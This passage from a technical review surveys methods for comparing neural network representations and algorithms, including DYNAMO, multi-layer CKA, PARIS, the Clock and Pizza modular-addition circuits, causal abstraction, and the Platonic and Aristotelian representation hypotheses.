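L_output = average over t of d(G̃(h̃ₜ), Gₙ(hₜ))

loss = L_hidden + λL_output

Here d is any suitable distance between outputs, and λ sets how much weight the outputs get. Vₙ has to map from the meta-model to the base model. If it mapped the other way, training could shrink both sides to zero and get a perfect score without the meta-model imitating anything.

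The algorithm is short:

1. Initialise the meta-model and the maps Vₙ, and set every θₙ to zero.
2. Pick a base model n at random, and an input from its dataset.
3. Run the base model on the input, and run the meta-model on the same input with θₙ.
4. Compute the loss, and use its gradient to update F̃, G̃, Vₙ and θₙ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until training ends, then plot the vectors θₙ.

For convolutional networks, successive blocks of layers take the place of time steps, and each block has its own map.

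Cotler and colleagues applied DYNAMO to recurrent networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or sorted news articles by topic. Its embeddings clearly separated networks by architecture, by task, and by whether they had trained on all, half or a quarter of the available data. The embeddings usually had 16 dimensions, but 2 to 6 principal components explained 95 per cent of their variance. Among ResNet-34 image classifiers, the map separated networks by training-set size and by how heavily the training images had been altered.

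Much of the separation between the image classifiers came from their outputs. When λ was set to 0, so that only hidden states counted, the classifiers no longer grouped by training-set size and grouped only weakly by image alteration. Cotler and colleagues infer that altering the images changes the learned features more than changing the amount of data does. Recurrent networks still formed groups at λ = 0, but the layout changed, with the news classifiers much closer together than the review classifiers. A DYNAMO map with λ = 1 therefore partly reflects behaviour, so a map with λ = 0 should accompany it.

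For comparison, Cotler and colleagues mapped the review classifiers using pairwise SVCCA distances, and the groups for training-set size were harder to see than in DYNAMO's map. The comparison favours DYNAMO, though, because only its map used the outputs.

The meta-model also works for values of θ that belong to no base model. Its accuracy changes smoothly as θ moves from one base model's value to another's, and halfway between them it performs about as well as they do. Cotler and colleagues then froze a meta-model of 20 review classifiers and adjusted only θ, using extra labelled reviews equal to 1 per cent of the full training set. It reached 86.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 per cent for the best base model. A meta-model of ten base models reached 85.4 per cent and a meta-model of one reached 81.6 per cent, so most of the gain depended on having several base models. The meta-model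 had also trained on a further half of the data, without labels, that was not used to train the base models.

Cotler and colleagues looked for fixed points in the meta-model to see what positions on the map mean. Networks that classify reviews as positive or negative are known to add up positive and negative words along a line of approximate fixed points. The meta-model's lines had nearly the same shape within each group on the map and changed gradually between groups, from short and thick for networks trained on half the data to long and thin for those trained on all of it.

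These lines belong to the meta-model, however. The base models share their arrangement if every Vₙ is invertible, which Cotler and colleagues offer as a plausible speculation, but the loss doesn't require it. Of the two networks that decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, one flips a flag and the other counts. A meta-model that kept both a flag and a count could imitate both networks with the same θ, because one map could read the flag and the other the count. The recurrent meta-models had room for this, with 512 hidden units compared with the base models' 256. Two networks at the same point may therefore use different algorithms.

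DYNAMO also requires all the base models to take the same kind of input, so it can't compare a character-level language model with a word-level one. The choice of distance also affects the results. For the ResNets, measuring hidden-state errors by their absolute size rather than their square separated the groups more clearly.

### Training runs in prediction space

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, ignore hidden layers and map networks by their outputs alone. A network's position is the full list of probabilities it gives to every class for every image. For networks u and v and N images, the distance is

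d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σ over images of log Σ over classes of √(p_u p_v)

If both networks give an image the probabilities (0.8, 0.2), that image adds 0 to the sum. If one gives (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.2, 0.8), it adds −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation, image alteration and random start. Saving each network about 70 times during training gave 151,407 models, or more than 11 billion pairs. Training and analysis took about 60,000 GPU hours.

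The predictions on the training images have 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in the pairwise distances, and 50 captured 98 per cent. On test images, the first three captured 63 per cent. The method allows some dimensions to count negatively towards the distance, so two models can look far apart on the map when they are close.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because most networks start near "ignorance", with equal probabilities for every class, and successful ones end near the correct labels. But many routes connect these points, and the networks took similar ones that were not the shortest. Mao and colleagues suggest that the detour reflects learning easy images first and confusing ones later.

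Networks learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared training runs at equal progress. They measured progress by the nearest point on the shortest path from uniform guesses to correct predictions. Architecture made the most difference to the path a network took, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. Larger residual networks followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster. Even networks that had first memorised random labels soon joined the common path.

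Some models were far from it. About 1,500 models, from 370 training runs, were no more accurate than guessing, but their predictions were quite different from ignorance. More than half of these networks eventually reached zero training error.

The results show that different networks learn to answer the same images in a similar order, but they are weaker evidence about hidden layers.

### Several layers at once

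Most similarity measures compare one layer with one other, so a map of whole networks depends on which layer the researcher picks. Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, still used one layer per network, but described it in a way that later work extended to several. They turned the distances between inputs into probabilities for a random walk, in which the walker usually steps to a nearby input:

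Wᵢⱼ = exp(−distanceᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ

The distance between two networks is then ‖P − P′‖. On maps of 200 networks each, the most accurate networks lay close together. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the average distance between the ten most accurate networks was 0.08 of the average over all pairs, compared with 0.23 using the raw distances between inputs. But the networks on each map had the same initial weights and differed only in three training settings, so the shared initial weights may explain part of the clustering.

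Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine the random walks of several layers. They centre each layer's table of similarities, rescale it and add a constant so that its rows become probabilities. They then multiply the layers' matrices together:

P_network = P_L … P₂P₁

The product's entry for two inputs is large when some third input is close to the first in one layer and close to the second in the next layer. Applying CKA, or a related measure called distance correlation, to the two networks' products gives one score for the pair of networks.

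The table gives rank correlations from ReSi's accuracy and output tests, where higher is better.

| Test and model | CKA, one layer | Best earlier measure | CKA, several layers | Distance correlation, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy, VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
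| Outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Combining layers helped most with the language models, though not with BERT's outputs, and it made the ResNet18 results worse. On Ding and colleagues' difficult antonym test, it gave a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the best of the three older measures.

The best choice of layers depended on the test. Layers spread through the network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. A researcher who doesn't know the answer in advance can't choose layers this well. Using every layer doesn't work either, because when many such matrices are multiplied together, the rows of the product become nearly identical and the differences between inputs disappear.

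### Predicting similarity from the weights

All these maps require running every network on the same inputs. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained PARIS, a predictor that estimates the similarity of two layers from the networks' architectures and weights alone.

PARIS represents a layer as a graph of all the computation that leads up to it, with the weights attached to the connections. Reordering the units only relabels the graph's nodes, so it doesn't affect the prediction. In attention, the matrices W_Q and W_K determine how strongly tokens attend to each other. Both can change without affecting the result if their product W_QW_Kᵀ stays the same, so PARIS uses the product instead of the separate matrices.

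Training PARIS still requires activations, which Lin and colleagues used to measure the similarity of many pairs of layers in one set of networks, with CKA and other measures. They then tested the predictor on networks it hadn't seen. The networks were ResNets and vision transformers of various widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One version of PARIS gives each layer a reusable embedding. In three of the four settings, its predictions correlated better with the measured scores than those of any other method that encodes layers separately. A version that processes both layers together was more accurate but has to run again for every pair.

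They also used the predictions to choose which networks to stitch together. Each method picked five of 20 possible joins before anyone trained a connecting map. PARIS's picks lost less accuracy than those of the other methods, although PARIS was never trained on stitching results.

Lin and colleagues report that PARIS compares a pair about 37 times faster, but this figure excludes the time needed to train the predictor and encode each network. PARIS is therefore worthwhile mainly for large collections that researchers search repeatedly. Because it learns to reproduce existing scores, it also reproduces any flaws in them. For two networks, it outputs a table of scores for pairs of layers. Mapping whole networks would require a rule for combining these scores into one distance, which Lin and colleagues leave for future work.

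## Whether similar representations mean the same algorithm

To test how far representations are a guide to algorithms, researchers use networks they already understand, and the simplest of these are linear.

### One function, many hidden geometries

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, with hidden activations W₁x. Many pairs of weight matrices have the same product, and so the same outputs, but different hidden activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight matrices that fits a training set as well as possible. They then asked which extra requirements settle the hidden geometry. Here X holds the training inputs:

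| Quantity kept as small as possible | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|
| None | Almost free |
| ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation or reflection |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation or reflection |

Suppose two linear networks, each with two layers, must output the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), unchanged. The first keeps both coordinates the same in each layer. The second triples the first coordinate in the hidden layer and divides it by 3 in the output layer, so its hidden representations form the corners of a rectangle. Noise in the inputs affects both networks equally because the product of their weight matrices, W₂W₁, is the same. But small random errors in the weights add about 2.8 times as much squared error to the second network's output as to the first's. The squared weights sum to 4 in the first network and 11.1 in the second.

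Braun and colleagues prove the general version. Robustness to input noise requires only the second row of the table, which leaves the hidden geometry almost unconstrained, while robustness to weight noise requires the third. Performance on new data depends only on W₂W₁, so good performance doesn't determine the geometry either.

A network's hidden representations can change greatly without changing its predictions. In a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, researchers rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also made changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

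When Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift among equally good solutions, RSA scores involving the "almost free" kinds varied unpredictably, even between networks computing the same function. Scores between the fixed kinds stayed constant, but the kinds in the third and fourth rows generally have different geometries, so two networks computing the same function can still score below 1.

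Ordinary training often favours small weights, which may be why separately trained networks look as similar as they do. But the analysis covers all the solutions and doesn't show which one training will reach.

### When equal outputs guarantee a linear match

A different guarantee applies to the last hidden layer of networks that end in a softmax. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for input x, written as a row of d numbers, and let g(y) be the weights for output y. Then

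log p(y|x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a second network of the same width, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Subtracting the equation for some reference output y₀ removes Z:

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

Now choose d other outputs and put their weight differences in the columns of D and D′. The equations become f(x)D = f′(x)D′, so if both matrices are invertible,

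f(x) = f′(x)D′D⁻¹

The same linear map relates the two layers for every input. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma established results of this kind in 2021 under the name linear identifiability.

The result requires at least d + 1 outputs with sufficiently varied weights, which rules out a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 units before its ten outputs. GPT-2 small has 768 units and about 50,000 tokens, so it could qualify. But the two networks must also give exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained language models never do. If D is close to having no inverse, D⁻¹ can turn a tiny difference in outputs into a large one in activations. The result also doesn't cover earlier layers, where most of the computation happens. And since the map can stretch the activations, CKA may be low even when the guarantee holds.

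### High scores with differently organised units

Conversely, it's easy to build networks with the same representation but different functions by copying a network's early layers and changing the later ones. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler difference in how a layer divides work among its units.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. In some networks, an extra loss pulled together units that responded most strongly to the same digit, so that units specialized. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. The table gives average similarity to networks trained without the extra loss, over 20 random starts.

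| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the measure in the last row detected the change. It treats each unit as a point whose position depends on the unit's responses to all the inputs, then uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how well the distances among the points in one cloud can match those in another.

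The networks differed in other ways. With specialist units, different digits relied on less similar sets of units, and accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28 per cent, compared with 32 per cent without specialist units.

The other three measures ignore rotations, so it isn't surprising that they missed this. It is less clear whether the specialists amount to a different algorithm. Both kinds of network might take the same steps but spread them over their units differently, like the network in the first section that stored its flag as a mixture. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies the circuits that cause the output.

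Grujičić's philosophical paper *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* argues that a high RSA score between a network and a brain leaves the mechanism open, because the dissimilarity measure affects which mechanisms RSA picks out and nothing in current practice settles which measure is relevant to object recognition. For example, the activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have a correlation distance of zero but a Euclidean distance of 33.7. Correlation is the right choice if later processing uses only the relative pattern, while Euclidean distance is better if it also uses the overall strength. This problem seems easier to solve for artificial networks, because a researcher can rescale the activations and see whether the output changes.

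### Two ways to add on a circle

Better evidence comes from networks whose algorithm researchers have worked out. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Hours on a 12-hour clock add modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets the spacing. They then computed the sum in one of two ways.

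The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, as in cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)), and attention can perform it.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds the line through the centre that contains their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their midpoint is on the line from 15° to 195°. The midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the correct sum for both pairs. The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLUs can easily compute absolute values.

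The weakness of Pizza is numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a possible answer c show the difference:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Only Pizza's score depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues used this, and the symmetry of the gradients, to tell the networks apart:

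| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score that remains when a − b is fixed | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when only three circles are kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. In networks trained with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention, they found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

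A similarity score can mislead about whether two networks use the same algorithm. Suppose a Clock network and a Pizza network each use one circle with k = 3. Their embeddings of the numbers are the same, so CKA at that layer is 1 even though their algorithms differ. Now suppose two Clock networks use k = 3 and k = 17. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of numbers, so CKA is 0 even though both networks use the same algorithm. Real networks use several circles, so their scores would usually be less extreme.

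### A dispute about the two algorithms

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that trained networks use two different algorithms. They grouped the units in the first layer after attention by frequency and studied each group's values before the ReLU. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, these values formed a filled disc for both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, and two principal components explained over 99 per cent of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs that most activated each unit had nearly the same distribution for both types of attention.

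When a network received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, it formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore suggest that all these networks learn the same geometric object or a linear projection of it.

This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but whether the networks therefore use the same algorithm is still in question. A shared disc doesn't by itself explain why a − b affected one network's outputs so much more than the other's.

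*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the networks more abstractly. By the Chinese remainder theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify a whole number below 15. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and several circles together leave only one. Clock and Pizza are both versions of this procedure. They are one algorithm at this level of detail and two at a finer level, so whether they count as the same depends on the level chosen.

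### Universality in group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a way of combining two elements that can always be undone. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats it together with bitwise XOR, which compares two strings of bits position by position. Another group operation is performing one reordering of five objects after another.

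Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a general algorithm for such tasks:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each possible answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock formula. Most groups have several families of suitable matrices, and a network can use any selection of them.

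Their main network learned to combine the 120 reorderings of five objects. Two families of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on test data by 70 per cent, so the rest was evidently noise.

Networks with different designs, trained on different groups, consistently learned this algorithm. But which families they used, how many, and in what order they learned them varied with the random initialization. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, where networks share general principles, and against strong universality, where they share the same features and circuits. Studying one network can therefore reveal the options available to others, but not which ones a particular network uses. A similarity measure could easily miss the shared algorithm, because different families occupy unrelated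 directions.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to say that an algorithm describes a network at a chosen level of detail. The researcher writes the algorithm as variables connected by rules and proposes an alignment that maps groups of the network's activations to those variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a version with two conditions. First, the activations must map to the values the algorithm's variables would have. Second, changing the activations and then applying the alignment must give the same result as applying the alignment and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Activation patching can test the second condition.

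Take the network that decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s by flipping a flag at each 1. After the first two symbols of 1101, the flag is 0. We replace the hidden state with the one from 1001 at the same point, where the flag is 1, and let the network read the remaining 0 and 1. Under this algorithm, the flag should end at 0, so the answer should change from "odd" to "even".

The network that counts the 1s passes the same test. The test changes its count from 2 to 1, the count then rises to 2 again, and the network answers "even". If the alignment maps even counts to 0 and odd counts to 1, both "flip a flag" and "count the 1s" are valid descriptions of this network. More than one explanation can therefore pass every test.

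Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Denis Sutter and colleagues found the same year that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for the task fits if the alignment can be any function, which makes causal abstraction trivial. An overly powerful alignment can do the computation itself, just as an overly powerful probe or stitching map can.

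### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by comparing sets of networks. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it.

Their method generates variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Each round takes a model and a variant from each side, and makes two comparisons:

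1. Is the first model's representation at least as close to its own variant's as to the second model's?
2. Is the second model's representation at least as close to its own variant's as to the first model's?

The distance is the error left when linear regression predicts each representation from the other. If s is the number of "yes" answers over n rounds,

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. With 170 "yes" answers in 100 rounds, s/n is 1.7 and the score is 0.3.

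To create a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva hand-built six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. For each solution, they trained 100 variants with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

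Scores were high between networks with the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The method therefore seems to detect partly similar solutions as well as identical ones. But the test may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers trained the variants of each solution to match the internal steps of the same hand-built network.

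Sun and Toneva next tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unused attention heads with their outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences.

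The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the circuit studies, but models in a family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. Two Pythia models each scored unexpectedly high with one GPT-2 model, for unknown reasons. A stronger test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm.

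A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for full stops, other sentence endings and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar. It was no higher for articles and prepositions. Nobody knows whether GPT-2 actually uses the same algorithm for both tasks, so the result is only suggestive.

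Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance between algorithms, d_alg, to the distance between representations, d_rep:

(d_rep − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ d_alg ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_rep + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

The proof assumes that the two models' outputs differ by at most Δ, and that a small change to a circuit changes its representation by at most L times as much. The distance between implementations must depend only on certain components, which the representations determine to within an error of ω. Each layer must also be a linear function of the model's output, and vice versa, to within an error of δ₁ in one model and δ₂ in the other. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each algorithm can vary.

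Even if the representations match perfectly (d_rep = 0), the upper bound allows the algorithms to differ by κ₁ + κ₂ or more. The assumption about layers is also very strong. If it held exactly and the two models had equal outputs, every layer in both would be a linear function of those outputs, and the representations would match regardless of which algorithms the models used. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

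## Whether large models converge on one representation

Researchers could work out how the modular-addition networks compute because those networks are tiny. For large models, they rely mostly on similarity scores, some of which rise as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

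The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and events in the world cast them. The shared representation would capture which events tend to occur together.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, a representation must satisfy more constraints to work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer possible representations. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, while two small ones might reach different approximations. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, which would make a very large network less likely to do the same job in an unusual way. Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks gives the third cause some support, since keeping the weights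 small fixed the networks' hidden geometry up to rotation.

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealised world of separate events. They consider a contrastive learner, which learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, its representation f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b together and c is a constant. If boats and the sea each appear in 10 per cent of observations, and together in 5 per cent, the logarithm is log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61. For unrelated things it is 0. An image model and a text model would learn the same values, provided that every event has exactly one image and exactly one description.

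Real captions break that condition. If a text uses "vehicle" for both boats and cars, and the cars are as common as the boats but never appear by the sea, the value for "vehicle" and "sea" is log(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure, but rejects the Platonic reading and points out that the derivation assumes this one-to-one match. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also found that longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as the argument would suggest.

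### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input i, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each representation, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 3, a photograph of a harbour might have a beach, a ship and a bridge as its neighbours in a vision model. If its caption's neighbours in a language model are the ship, the bridge and a market, the harbour scores 2/3, whereas Jaccard similarity would give 2/4. Unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

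Huh and colleagues first compared the representations of 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other vision tasks had more similar representations. Competence may not fully explain this similarity. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive methods, many of them on synthetic images, so the weaker models may differ partly because they were never trained on photographs.

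Huh and colleagues also compared vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were given 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and the language models were given only the captions. For each pair of models, they averaged the language model's activations over the caption's tokens, scored every pair of layers by how many nearest neighbours they shared, and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

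The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours. They would share 0.1 by chance, or slightly more because the best pair of layers was picked. The agreement is therefore real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that separately trained vision and language models can agree as much as models explicitly trained to align images with text, but far less than two models of the same modality. The trend persists for newer language models when the captions contain enough information. A low score therefore seems normal when comparing images with text, but it also means that representations still depend heavily on the kind of input.

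### What remains after calibration

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the cross-modal test on 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, and used shuffled inputs to correct for width and the choice of the best layers. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

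| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These correlations measure how steadily a score rises, not how much, so CKA's raw correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so its fall to about zero presumably comes from correcting for the choice of layers.

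Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears. That describes debiased CKA well, but the 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible. All 204 pairs also scored above chance on both global and neighbour-based measures. Image and text models therefore share some global structure, but there is little sign that they share more of it as they improve.

The evidence for agreement about local distances was much weaker. Gröger and colleagues tested it with a version of CKA that counts two inputs as similar only if they are very close. At the narrowest setting, agreement between most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. The raw scores there were near 1, probably because each input counted as similar to almost nothing but itself in both models. If so, the test had little to compare, and the result is weak evidence that the distances differ.

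These results led them to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because identical distances would guarantee identical neighbours, but not the reverse. For example, inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as inputs at 0, 1 and 100, although the distances are very different.

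The results also count against the idealised derivation, because if two models had the same dot products apart from a constant, centring would remove the constant and CKA would be exactly 1. We would need a different derivation to explain why only the neighbours converge, which Gröger and colleagues call the key open question.

### Links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing mutual neighbours with CKA changes two things at once, because mutual neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in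 common. If one model's tree links photographs A–B, B–C and C–D, and another's links A–B, B–C and B–D, the score is 2/3.

After calibration, this score also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the mutual-neighbour score over the 204 pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the two measures overlap, because the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. So the result shows that some global structure converges, but much of the score still comes from close neighbours.

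They then required the distances to match as well, giving each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log(d_X/d_Y)| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. For lengths that differ by 10 per cent, w is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the average score survived.

| τ | Mutual neighbours | Spanning tree |
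|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the weights can only reduce them. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened for both measures. The same happened with videos and captions. But the distances don't differ greatly, since the 39.2 per cent at τ = 0.1 is about what a uniform difference of 10 per cent would produce. This closeness may mean little, because in wide layers most pairs of inputs tend to be about equally far apart.

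*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raised the number of inputs from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between language performance and agreement weakened. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs, but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend also flattened with a wider neighbourhood of 100 out of 1,024 inputs. Better models may therefore agree more about broad groups, such as pictures of boats, without agreeing much more about which two boats are most alike.

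*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly objects that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength under different settings. It proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of criteria they satisfy, which seems more useful than seeking a single answer about whether they converge.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

Huh and colleagues predicted that convergence might let researchers translate between representations without paired examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for text embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce for a whole passage. The training data for its method, vec2vec, includes no passage embedded by both models, so the method learns the correspondence from the overall arrangement of each set of vectors.

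A successful translation needs the arrangement of passages to be irregular and similar in both models. For example, if three passages form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 in each model, only one matching of the corners fits, however the second triangle is rotated. If the triangles were equilateral, the side lengths would not distinguish one corner from another.

vec2vec gives each model its own adapter, A₁ or A₂, followed by a translator T that all the models share. After training, a passage with embeddings u and v in the two models satisfies

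T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v))

In one test, the method translated embeddings into those of a model called GTR and compared each result with 8,192 candidates.

| Method | Average cosine with the true embedding | Correct passage ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

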